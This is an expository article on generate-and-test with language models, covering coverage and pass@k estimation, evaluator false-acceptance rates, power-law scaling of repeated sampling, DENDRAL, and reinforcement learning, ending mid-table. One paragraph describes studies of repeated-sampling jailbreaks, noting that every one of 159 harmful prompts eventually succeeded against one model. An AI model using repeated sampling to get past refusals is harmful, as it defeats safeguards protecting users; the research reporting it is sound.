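# When a crude candidate generator with a strong evaluator is enough

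## Generators, evaluators and what "enough" means

Generate-and-test is a problem-solving method in which one procedure proposes candidate answers and another checks them. The proposer can be bad at the task, provided that it sometimes produces a right answer and the checker can identify it. Programmers have used the method since the early years of artificial intelligence. It suits large language models well because a model can produce a different answer each time someone samples it, so a user can collect hundreds of attempts at one problem.

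The generator proposes candidates. It may be a language model, a program that randomly changes existing candidates, or an enumeration of every possibility. The evaluator checks the candidates, using a method such as a suite of software tests, a proof checker, or a second language model that grades answers. Papers also call it a verifier, judge, critic or reward model. How much a good evaluator can make up for a poor generator depends on a few probabilities, two of which share a name in the literature.

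### Propose, check, select

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model for writing Python. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested it on HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems with unit tests, which run a program on an input and compare the output with the expected one. One problem asks for a function that takes a list of integers and returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions, counting positions from zero. In the prompt's three examples, [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] should give 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321] should give 0.

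Suppose the evaluator runs each candidate program on those three lists and accepts it if all three outputs match. The first candidate adds up every odd element, regardless of position. It returns 13 on the first list, so the evaluator rejects it. The second adds up the single-digit numbers in even positions. That rule is wrong, but it happens to return 12, 9 and 0, so the evaluator accepts it. The third candidate is correct and is also accepted.

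The second program passed because of a specification gap, the difference between what the evaluator tests and what the user wants. An exact checker is an evaluator that never accepts a candidate that violates its stated specification. The three-list test is an exact checker for "produces these three outputs", but it can accept programs that don't do what the sentence in the prompt asks. A candidate can therefore be correct by the test's standard and still fail the user's, which is the standard that ultimately matters.

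After checking its candidates, a system needs a selection rule to decide which one to return. Under "first accepted", the system above returns the wrong program, because it came up before the right one. Under "highest score", the system returns the candidate that the evaluator scores highest, which is called best-of-N when there are N candidates. Majority voting returns the most common answer. It needs no separate evaluator, but it works only where answers are short enough to coincide, as in arithmetic. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate by itself. The difference matters when every candidate is wrong, because a ranker still picks one, while a verifier can reject them all. Some systems also check partial solutions,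 using a step evaluator (called a process verifier or process reward model in papers).

The rule for choosing among samples can matter as much as the choice of model. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single sample per problem. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem, picking the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model solved 44.5%, and picking one that passed the unit tests solved 77.5%. The same unit tests graded the final answer, so 77.5% is what a perfect selector would achieve.

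### Success rate, coverage and the evaluator's two error rates

The success rate p is the probability that one sample from the generator is correct on a given problem. For the 12-billion-parameter Codex it was 0.17 on the odd-elements problem, 0.9 on a problem that asks for every number in a list plus one, and 0.005 on one that asks for a scrambled string to be decoded. If samples are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Coverage is the probability that at least one succeeds:

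coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten samples, coverage on the three problems is nearly 100%, 84% and 5%. A problem is a blind spot if p is zero, or so small that no feasible N gives useful coverage.

Over a whole benchmark, coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, which papers on code call pass@N or pass@k. It has to be calculated for each problem first and then averaged. The three problems have a mean success rate of 0.36, and ten samples at that rate would give 99% coverage, but the true average over the three is 63%. The success rate p also depends on how the model is sampled. For a 679-million-parameter Codex, the best sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. The higher temperature gives more varied samples, which helps over many attempts because coverage requires only one correct sample.

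Two rates describe an accept-or-reject evaluator. The true acceptance rate τ is the share of correct candidates that it accepts. The false acceptance rate f is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. What a user sees is neither of these. The user sees accepted answers and wants to know how many of them are right, which is the precision:

precision = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Precision depends on the generator as well as the evaluator. Suppose a hypothetical evaluator accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, and it receives 1,000 candidates for each of the two harder Codex problems.

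| | p = 0.17 | p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates, all accepted | 170 | 5 |
| Wrong candidates | 830 | 995 |
| Wrong candidates accepted (f = 5%) | about 42 | about 50 |
| Precision | 80% | 9% |
| Share of accepted candidates that are wrong | 20% | 91% |

Both columns use the same evaluator, with the same f. The last row goes from a nuisance to near-total failure only because the same generator produces so few correct programs on the harder problem.

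Papers use "false positive rate" both for f and for the quantity in that last row. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses it for f. Stroebl and colleagues counted how many programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests failed a more thorough set, which measures the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. They find that this share is higher for weaker models, whereas Iyengar finds that f rises with the generator's capability. Both findings can be true, because a stronger model's mistakes may be more plausible and pass the tests more often, while its correct answers are so much more common that a smaller share of the accepted candidates is wrong.

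### Two factors of success

A system succeeds when the generator has produced a correct candidate and the selection rule picks it. Iyengar writes this as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

The first factor is coverage, which depends on the generator and on N. The second depends mainly on the evaluator and the selection rule, but also on the generator, which determines how many wrong candidates compete with the right one and how convincing they are.

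*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which the first factor, coverage, rose while the second fell. The researchers sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried majority voting and reward models to choose the final answer, and the accuracy of the method that gained most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. Dividing that accuracy by coverage gives the second factor, which fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Accuracy improved so little because the additional correct answers were rare among the wrong ones.

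An evaluator does more harm by accepting wrong candidates than by rejecting correct ones. If it rejects some correct candidates but never accepts a wrong one, the effective success rate drops from p to τp, where τ is the fraction of correct candidates it accepts, and drawing more samples can make up for the loss. If it accepts wrong candidates, more samples cannot raise precision on a given problem, so precision limits the success rate however large N becomes.

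### Estimating coverage from samples

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and note whether any is correct. Each problem then contributes a bare yes or no, and the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of samples per problem (200, for k up to 100), counted the correct ones, c, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the share of all k-sample subsets that contain no correct sample. Any particular k samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction averages over every such subset, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k, and the estimator is unbiased.

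Estimating p as c/n and putting it into the coverage formula is a shortcut that gives answers that are too low on average. With ten samples, one of them correct, exactly half of the five-sample subsets contain the correct one, so the estimator returns 0.50, while the shortcut returns 0.41. The shortcut in effect draws from the pool with replacement, so it can pick the same failure twice. Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not fully close even when n was more than five times k, so a lab that used the shortcut could improve its reported score just by drawing more samples.

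The estimator assumes n independent attempts at the same problem, and it varies less when n is large relative to k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases run on a single program as n. A program that passes 180 of 200 tests counts as one failed attempt. Even when applied correctly, the formula measures only coverage, the first of the two factors. It does not measure whether anyone could pick out the correct sample without the answer key.

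### Three meanings of "enough"

People who say that a weak generator with a good evaluator is enough may have any of three standards in mind.

One meaning of "enough" is matching a single sample from a stronger generator. Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub that come with the project's own tests. One attempt per issue solved 15.9%. With 250 attempts, at least one passed the tests on 56% of issues, against 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. This comparison assumes that solutions that pass the tests are correct. According to Stroebl and colleagues, a weak model can never catch up through more sampling if its precision is lower than the strong model's single-sample accuracy. On a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests, several models had precision below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy.

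Another standard is cost. On the same software issues, five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.62% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.00% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. This result does not hold for every task. Brown and colleagues compared 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models using the same amount of computation. The small model had better coverage on MATH and grade-school arithmetic, but the large one almost always did better on competitive programming. These figures cover only the generator and exclude the cost of running the tests.

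The third standard is reliability, which means the system's answers are right often enough to act on. Stroebl and colleagues score a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts as −L, and no answer as 0. Returning an accepted answer is worthwhile only if precision exceeds L / (1 + L). If a buggy program does four times as much harm as a working one does good, that threshold is 80%, and at eight times it is 89%. The researchers found that when the model is weak and L is large, the best number of attempts can be zero.

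A system can be good enough by one standard and not by another. With the evaluator from the table and the problem with p = 0.17, a system that returns the first accepted program and gives up after six candidates returns a program 76% of the time. Of the programs it returns, 80% are right, so it succeeds about 61% of the time, slightly more often than a single sample from a stronger model with a success rate of 0.6. It draws 3.6 candidates on average, so it is also cheaper if one strong sample costs more than 3.6 weak samples and their checks. But it isn't good enough for a user who needs 95% of returned programs to be right, and raising the six-candidate limit wouldn't help, because the share that are right would stay at 80%.

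### Generate-and-test and DENDRAL

The price comparisons above leave out the cost of checking, which shaped one of the first serious applications of the method. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) called generation-and-test the hallmark of AI programs for two decades. His own example was DENDRAL, a Stanford project begun in 1965 to work out the structure of an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into under an electron beam. A program called the Structure Generator listed every chemically plausible arrangement of the atoms without using the spectrum. A second program, the Predictor, computed the spectrum each arrangement should produce and compared it with the real one.

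Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg write in *On Generality and Problem Solving* that for larger molecules this procedure "breaks down because the generator is too prolific and the test is too expensive". They first tried to prune early by running the Predictor on partial structures. That failed, partly because the checks were still too slow and partly because the theory applied mostly to the ends of a molecule, while the generator built outward from the centre. They succeeded by moving chemical knowledge out of the tester and into a Planner, which used the spectrum to determine in advance which structures the generator should leave out. For 3-octanone, the Planner cut 698 plausible structures to four, and the Predictor ranked the right one first. One amine with 20 carbon atoms had 14,715,813 possible structures. Planning from the mass spectrum alone left 1,284,792, and adding data from a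 second instrument left only one, so no testing was needed.

Two decades later, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) concluded in *DENDRAL* that a designer should apply as much knowledge as possible at the planning stage, where it cuts the search most. They added that this is not always possible, because the theory of mass spectrometry could generally be used to rule out a candidate only once its structure was complete.

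## How coverage grows with the number of samples

DENDRAL's generator listed every plausible structure, so the list always included the right one. A language model samples at random, so whether a correct candidate turns up depends on the success rate p and the number of samples the user draws. This relation is simple for a single problem but more complicated for a whole benchmark, because a minority of very hard problems determines the shape of the coverage curve.

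### The 3/p rule

Coverage on one problem is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N samples fail. For 95% coverage that chance has to come down to 0.05:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. That leaves

N ≈ 3/p

If each sample succeeds with probability p, 95% coverage, meaning a 95% chance of at least one success, takes about 3/p samples. That is about 3,000 samples for a problem with p = 0.001 and about 600 for the Codex problem with p = 0.005. The approximation is still close at p = 0.17, where it gives 18 samples and the exact answer is 17. Coverage of 50% takes about 0.7/p samples, and 99% takes about 4.6/p. Drawing 1/p samples produces one success on average, but about 37% of the time it produces none.

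So a generator that is ten times worse on a problem needs ten times as many samples, and the evaluator has ten times as many candidates to check. Coverage is small, roughly N × p, when N is well below 1/p. Every further 3/p samples divide the chance of failure by 20, so failure quickly becomes rare once N is well above 1/p.

### Why average success rates mislead

Benchmarks usually report an average success rate, and putting that average into the formula greatly overestimates coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per try on MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 1 − 0.73^10, or 96% coverage. Iyengar gets 61% by using the measured rate for each problem. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so ten tries at each of those add little coverage. As with the three Codex problems, most of the tries on easy problems are unnecessary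 and don't help solve the hard ones.

The simple formula gives an upper bound on coverage when applied to an average success rate. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this in *When More Sampling Hurts* using Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The failure probability (1 − p)^N is convex in p, so problems of uneven difficulty go unsolved more often on average than identical problems with the same mean success rate. Spreading the difficulties further apart at the same average can only increase the overestimate.

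### Up to 10,000 samples per problem

The gap can be enormous at large N, as Brown and colleagues showed in 2024. They used five tasks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), the harder MATH problems, MATH problems restated for the Lean proof checker (MiniF2F-MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and GitHub issues (SWE-bench Lite). They drew 10,000 samples per problem on the first four tasks but only 250 on SWE-bench Lite, because each attempt there is a whole session of navigating and editing a codebase.

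The table sets three of their results beside the coverage that the average success rate would predict if all problems were equally hard.

| Generator and task | One sample | Samples | Predicted from the average | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 86% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | nearly 100% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | nearly 100% | 56% |

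The measured gains are still large. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, solved over 300 times as many programming problems with 10,000 samples as with one. GPT-4o beat the Llama and DeepSeek models on all five tasks when each model had one sample, but the weaker models overtook GPT-4o's one-sample results on every task once they had enough samples. All eight models in the Pythia family, which are open models of up to 12 billion parameters, scored zero on CodeContests even with 10,000 samples, perhaps because their training data contained little code.

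Some of Pythia-160M's correct answers on MATH may be lucky guesses. The researchers counted a sample as correct if its final answer matched, whatever the reasoning, and 10,000 tries give a very small model many chances to hit a short answer by luck. They read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems from a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and judged it sound in 96 cases, but they did not do the same for Pythia-160M.

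That check also bears on whether an evaluator could select the correct answers. MATH and GSM8K come with no automatic evaluator, so coverage on them is the score a perfect evaluator would achieve. Majority voting and reward models, alone or combined, levelled off at around 100 samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 41% on MATH with these methods, while its coverage rose to 98.44%. Most of the reasoning checked was sound, so a better evaluator could have used it to identify correct answers, at least on GSM8K. No evaluator could have been expected to do so if the correct answers had mostly come from nonsensical reasoning.

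Brown and colleagues fitted most of their coverage curves with

log c ≈ a·k^b

where c is coverage and k is the number of samples (N above). Both a and b are negative, so log c starts below zero and climbs towards it, and c climbs towards 1. Passing the curve through the two SWE-bench figures in the table gives a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. At five attempts it then predicts 27%, and the researchers measured 29.62%. The fit is looser than the well-known laws that relate a model's loss to its training compute, and on MiniF2F-MATH it is poor.

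They also noticed that models from one family have coverage curves of nearly the same shape. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of samples, a weaker model's curve is a stronger model's curve shifted to the right. The weaker model therefore needs more samples to reach a given level of coverage, but going from one level to another takes roughly the same multiple of samples for both models.

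### Where the power law comes from

The chance that all N samples fail falls exponentially with N on a single problem, but its average over a benchmark falls far more slowly, as a power of N. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reconciled these results by plotting each problem separately. In Brown and colleagues' Pythia samples on 128 MATH problems, failure on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, and the power law appeared only in the average.

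After N samples, the generator has solved nearly every problem whose per-sample success rate p is well above 1/N and hardly any whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/N. If a benchmark has many problems with tiny success rates, that share shrinks slowly as N grows.

To make this exact, suppose that near zero the density of success rates across problems behaves like C·p^(α−1), for constants C and α. The smaller α is, the more problems crowd towards zero. For large N, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), and substituting z = pN gives

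1 − coverage ≈ C ∫ e^(−pN) p^(α−1) dp = C·Γ(α)·N^(−α)

where Γ(α), the gamma function, is just a constant here. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) has this short derivation. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in N can arise only if the success rates have such a tail near zero. When coverage is close to 1, −log c is nearly equal to 1 − c, so this is the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted, with b = −α.

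*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) derives the same law by assuming that failure rates have a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Fits to Brown and colleagues' data give an exponent of about 0.35. With that exponent, halving the share of unsolved problems takes about seven times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 700 times as many.

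Levi also tried an explanation in which problems are equally hard but each new try is less independent of the earlier ones, so that k tries count as fewer than k independent ones. This version also fits the curves well, but Levi offers it only as an effective description. It is less convincing as a mechanism because fresh samples from the same prompt at the same settings are independent by construction, and Bay and Yearick measured near-zero dependence between tries at the same problem.

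The uneven-difficulty account also predicts when the power law should fail, and jailbreaking data support the prediction. Other researchers had sampled repeated attempts to jailbreak AI models, that is, to make them comply with harmful requests. The average success rate followed a power law for most models but rose faster than any power law for Llama 3 8B. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at that model's success rates prompt by prompt and found no heavy tail. All 159 prompts had worked within the sampling budget.

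The theorems don't explain why success rates should have a power-law tail. They also describe a smooth distribution, while a real benchmark has a finite number of problems. If every problem has some chance of success, coverage eventually approaches 100% exponentially, at a rate set by the hardest problem. If the generator can never solve some problems, coverage levels off below 100%.

### Forecasting coverage from a small experiment

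Coverage at large N depends on the problems with the smallest p, but a small experiment gets most of its successes from easy problems. Those successes provide little information about coverage at large N, because a problem with p = 0.25 will almost certainly be solved by then, just like one with p = 0.75.

The usual way to forecast coverage is to fit a straight line to its values at small N, with both axes logarithmic. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in this method. The points on the line come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are noisier than others. Worse, the early slope may come from a term that becomes negligible as N grows. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2. A line through the values at N = 1 and N = 10 predicts that 0.4% of problems will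 remain unsolved at 1,000 samples, but the true figure is 2.6%.

Their alternative fits a Beta distribution of success rates directly to the counts of successes and failures, and gives more of the samples to the hardest problems. With 10,000 samples in total, it forecast the true curves much more accurately than earlier methods did. They had measured those curves with 10,000 samples per problem. In Iyengar's comparison, the power law did slightly better than the Beta fit. Starting from 32 samples per problem on MATH and CodeContests, the power law missed coverage by 2.6 points on average at sample counts up to 8,192, and the Beta fit by 3.3. A Beta distribution can put too little weight on problems that nothing solves, which is the fault Iyengar found when forecasting a pool of software agents. An error of about three points is small enough for deciding whether more samples are worthwhile,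 but too large for choosing between two models with similar coverage.

Gains can also shrink sooner than a straight line would predict. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Coverage was 27% with one run and rose to 34%, 40%, 45% and 49% with 2, 4, 8 and 16 runs. The gain shrank by about one point with each doubling, and simple extrapolation suggested that further runs would add only about six more points. Newer models have since scored far higher than the old model could have reached with any number of runs, if the extrapolation was right.

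### When many cheap samples beat a few expensive ones

The 3/p rule also gives the cost of using a generator on one hard problem. If each sample costs d dollars, including its check, 95% coverage costs about 3d/p dollars. Of two generators, the one with the higher success rate per dollar, p/d, is therefore cheaper, even if its success rate per sample is lower.

Iyengar estimates the compute a sample takes by multiplying the model's size by the length of its output. By this measure, one sample from Llama-3-70B-Instruct takes as much compute as 7.8 samples from the 8B model on MATH and 10.7 on CodeContests. For the same compute, the small model is therefore more likely to solve a hard problem if its success rate per sample is at least 13% of the large model's on MATH, or at least 9% on CodeContests.

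Yet in Brown and colleagues' comparison at equal computation, the 8B model had higher coverage than the large model on mathematics, including Lean proofs, but usually had lower coverage on CodeContests, even though it saved more computation per sample there. This is probably because its success rate, as a fraction of the large model's, is much lower on hard programming problems than in mathematics.

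Task difficulty made a similar difference in an earlier study of programming. Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, compared the four sizes of Code Llama at equal computation or equal running time, and used unit tests to select from each model's outputs. On the two easier benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, the 7B and 13B models outperformed the 34B and 70B models at every budget, by 5 to 15 points when the budget was small. On HumanEval, the small models reached 60% in a quarter of the time the larger models took. On APPS, which is harder, the 13B model was still best at almost every budget, but the 7B model fell slightly behind at larger budgets. The researchers suspect that the minimum model size needed for a task depends on its difficulty.

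These results depend on the tests. When Hassid and colleagues ranked the 7B model's programs by their likelihood under a language model instead of testing them, the top-ranked program was worse than a single output from a larger model at the same budget. In Iyengar's simulation of an evaluator that sometimes accepts wrong answers, always using the strongest available model was near-optimal on MATH at large budgets, even though the 8B model has higher coverage for the same budget. At small budgets, this policy failed completely because the budget did not cover even one sample from the strongest model. With a budget of four small-model samples, drawing three from the 8B model solved 36% of problems.

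Counting arithmetic operations also flatters small models when answers are long. For each new token, the hardware has to read back a stored record of all the previous ones, called the KV cache, and that takes time too. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, include this in the price. Leaving out the prompt, their cost for one sample is

2PL + (r + I)·D·L²

where P is the number of parameters, L the length of the answer in tokens, D the size of the cache per token, r a constant of the model's design, and I the ratio of the hardware's computing speed to its memory speed. Only the first term shrinks in proportion to the model. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but for 32,000 tokens its cache takes 8 GB against the small model's 3.5 GB. For long chains of reasoning the second term dominates.

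With this price and a perfect evaluator, the best use of money on a set of AIME competition problems was to move up to a model of about 14 billion parameters before adding samples. The threshold was about 7 billion for a different family, the reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Under the older way of counting cost, repeated sampling from smaller models had looked like the cheapest way to reach high coverage. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that the largest model was the best choice whenever providers' prices rose no faster than the square root of model size.

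### Dividing a budget between training and sampling

A developer who knows in advance that users will sample many times can train a smaller model on more text. The standard recipe, known as Chinchilla, uses about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the compute needed to run the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares models under fixed budgets for both training and sampling, so smaller models can draw more samples. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, a model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9% coverage with about 27 samples. The best model trained by the standard recipe had 455 million parameters and reached 27.3% with about two samples, the most its budget allowed. The small, heavily trained models did better on all eight tasks. But every model had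 fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and on three of them neither kind of model got above 2%, so the result may not carry over to hard problems.

More training might change how fast coverage grows, as well as where it starts. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studied an exactly solvable linear model in which some inputs have much noisier answers than others. With a perfect evaluator, the exponent of the coverage curve rises as the training set grows, until the noise in the answers sets a limit. The best use of compute in this model is therefore to train until the exponent stops rising and then draw more samples. Brown and colleagues' coverage curves kept nearly the same shape across model sizes within a family. They varied model size rather than the amount of training data, but if Levi's result applies to language models at all, those models had probably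 already reached the limit.

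## How coverage failures show themselves

A system can draw thousands of candidates without producing a correct one. The generator may be unable to produce a correct answer, or it may produce one so rarely that the sampling budget runs out first. Adding a second generator won't help if it fails on the same problems. These failures need different remedies but look alike in the system's output, and an evaluator that makes mistakes can hide all of them.

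### Zero, nearly zero and shared failures

A generator that works through a list can easily have a success rate of exactly zero. If DENDRAL's Planner had wrongly ruled out the true structure, no amount of testing would have recovered it. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model, by contrast, gives every possible next token some positive probability, and so every finite answer has some too. For a language model, a success rate of exactly zero comes from the sampling settings, such as a length limit or a rule that discards unlikely tokens.

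A run of failures therefore puts an upper limit on p but cannot show that p is zero. If N samples all fail, the 95% upper limit on p solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05 and is about 3/N, by the same calculation as the 3/p rule. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 samples, so p is probably below 0.0003 on any one problem.

A low success rate is easy to mistake for inability when the sampling budget is small. Wu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a puzzle task called *dice*. It solved no puzzles with four attempts at each, 20% with 64, 54% with 2,048 and all of them with 8,192. Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solves 44 of 128 MATH problems, but after 10,000 samples it had solved 126 of the 128 at least once (98.44% coverage). Its success rate was therefore low but nonzero on at least 42 of the 44, although some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses.

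Different generators also tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B, a model from a different company, and found a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates on individual MATH problems. If two generators each failed on a third of problems and their failures were unrelated, both would fail on only a ninth. With a correlation that high, both fail on many more, so the second generator solves far fewer of the problems the first one missed.

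### The ceiling on perfect selection

Suppose a selector always picks a correct candidate when there is one. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, split its remaining failures into two parts:

share of problems with no correct candidate = B + R_N

B is the share of problems on which p = 0. R_N is the contribution of the other problems, which is the average of (1 − p)^N over all problems, counting those with p = 0 as zero. As N grows, R_N shrinks to zero while B stays the same. The accuracy of perfect selection therefore converges to 1 − B, and neither more samples nor a better evaluator can raise it above that limit.

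An experiment with finite N measures only the sum of B and R_N, so it gives an upper limit on B. Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. Coverage was 67.0% with one attempt per issue, 79.0% with eight and 79.2% with sixteen. Some of the unsolved issues may still have p above zero, even though coverage barely rose between eight and sixteen attempts.

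Eight attempts per issue left 105 issues unsolved, and eight more on each, 840 in all, solved about one. That suggests an average success rate of around 1 in 800 on these issues, though a single solved issue is weak evidence. At that rate, reaching 95% coverage on a typical issue would take over 2,000 attempts, so for most budgets these issues are blind spots whether or not p is zero.

### What the operator sees

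With an exact checker, the person running the system sees a coverage failure directly, because the checker accepts nothing. If the checker accepts every correct candidate, N rejections in a row mean that p, the probability that a generated candidate is correct, is probably below 3/N.

A long run of rejections can also come from a faulty evaluator. When Brown and colleagues sampled Llama-3-70B-Instruct on grade-school arithmetic, coverage stopped short of 100% because one problem's answer key was wrong. N rejections put an upper bound on τp, the rate at which the generator produces correct candidates that the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator rejects every correct answer to a problem (τ = 0), even a perfect generator will appear unable to solve it.

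An evaluator that sometimes accepts wrong candidates hides the failure. If p = 0, every candidate is wrong, and the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one of N is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If the generator never produces a correct candidate, the chance that the evaluator accepts a wrong one follows the coverage formula, with the false-acceptance rate f in place of p. For an evaluator that accepts one wrong candidate in a thousand (f = 0.001), that chance is 1% after 10 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. Every accepted answer is wrong, so precision is zero however long the search runs.

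An operator cannot distinguish a coverage failure from success by counting acceptances. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct and f the chance that the evaluator accepts a wrong one. A generator with p = 0.001 and a perfect evaluator produces acceptances at the same rate as a generator with p = 0 and an evaluator with f = 0.001. Suppose 20 of 100 problems have p = 0, and the system, with the same f, tries each up to 3,000 times, stopping at the first acceptance. It will return a wrong answer on about 19 of the 20. With ten tries per problem, it would probably have returned nothing on any of them, which is better if wrong answers do harm. Safety arguments that rely on the evaluator have to allow for wrong answers accepted in this way.

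### Telling generation failures from selection failures

The most direct test is to run the system on problems with known answers and check every candidate it generated, including those it did not return. Generation failed if none of the candidates is correct, and selection failed if the system passed over a correct one. The table shows this split for two generators that Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified and for Brown and colleagues' samples on MATH.

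| Generator and task | Coverage | Solved after selection | No correct candidate | Correct candidate passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Verified, 8 attempts | 79.0% | 76.4% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 79.2% | 67.0% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH, 100 samples | 82.9% | 40.5% | 17.1% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH, 10,000 samples | 98.4% | 41.4% | 1.6% | 57.0% |

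For GPT-5.4 nano, 89% of the remaining failures are generation failures, so a better evaluator could add at most 2.6 points. On MATH, most of the failures with 100 samples are selection failures. With 10,000 samples, almost all are, because the extra samples mostly turned generation failures into selection failures.

A similar test is to improve the evaluator and keep the candidates the same. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a language model compare Qwen's patches, and when they gave it access to the code repository, the share of issues solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. The patches were the same, so selection accounted for at least 2.6 percentage points of the shortfall.

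The slope of the coverage curve helps to distinguish a low success rate from a blind spot. If each doubling of N still solves new problems, more samples are worth drawing. If the curve has gone flat, as it did for GPT-5.4 nano between eight and sixteen attempts, the generator probably has to change. The curve must be measured with known answers or an exact checker. A curve that counts problems with at least one *accepted* candidate keeps rising even where p = 0, because false acceptances accumulate.

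A different generator provides another test. If it solves problems on which the first one always fails, those problems are solvable and the evaluator can recognise a solution, so the fault was in the first generator. Whether to keep the second generator is a separate question, since every sample from it is one fewer from the first. Suppose a fraction λ of N samples comes from generator B and the rest from generator A. The chance that all of them fail on a given problem is

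(1 − p_A)^((1−λ)N) × (1 − p_B)^(λN)

Averaging this over problems and taking the slope at λ = 0 gives the condition that Iyengar states. Mixing in some of B raises coverage if and only if

E[w log(1 − p_B)] < E[w log(1 − p_A)], where w = (1 − p_A)^N

E is the average over problems. The weight w is the chance that A fails N times in a row, so it is close to zero on problems that A solves easily. Whether B helps therefore depends on whether it does better than A on the problems that A still fails, and its overall success rate hardly matters. Coverage is also concave in λ, so if a small share of B does not help, a larger one won't either.

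Suppose generator A succeeds half the time on half of the problems and never on the others, while generator B succeeds 5% of the time on the problems A never solves and never on the rest. B's average success rate is 2.5%, a tenth of A's. Twenty samples from A alone give 50% coverage and twenty from B alone give 32%, but ten from each give 70%. If B's successes were instead on the problems A already solves, mixing would add nothing. Under a standard model of how success rates vary together, Iyengar proves that the gain from an even mix never increases as the correlation between the generators rises.

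### Does reinforcement learning narrow coverage?

Developers often train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, an automatic evaluator marks the answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. This substantially raises single-sample accuracy, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

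Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original (base) models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. The table tracks one training run of Qwen2.5-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems.

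| Training steps | One sample, training problems | 256 samples, training problems | One sample, new problems | 256 samples, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
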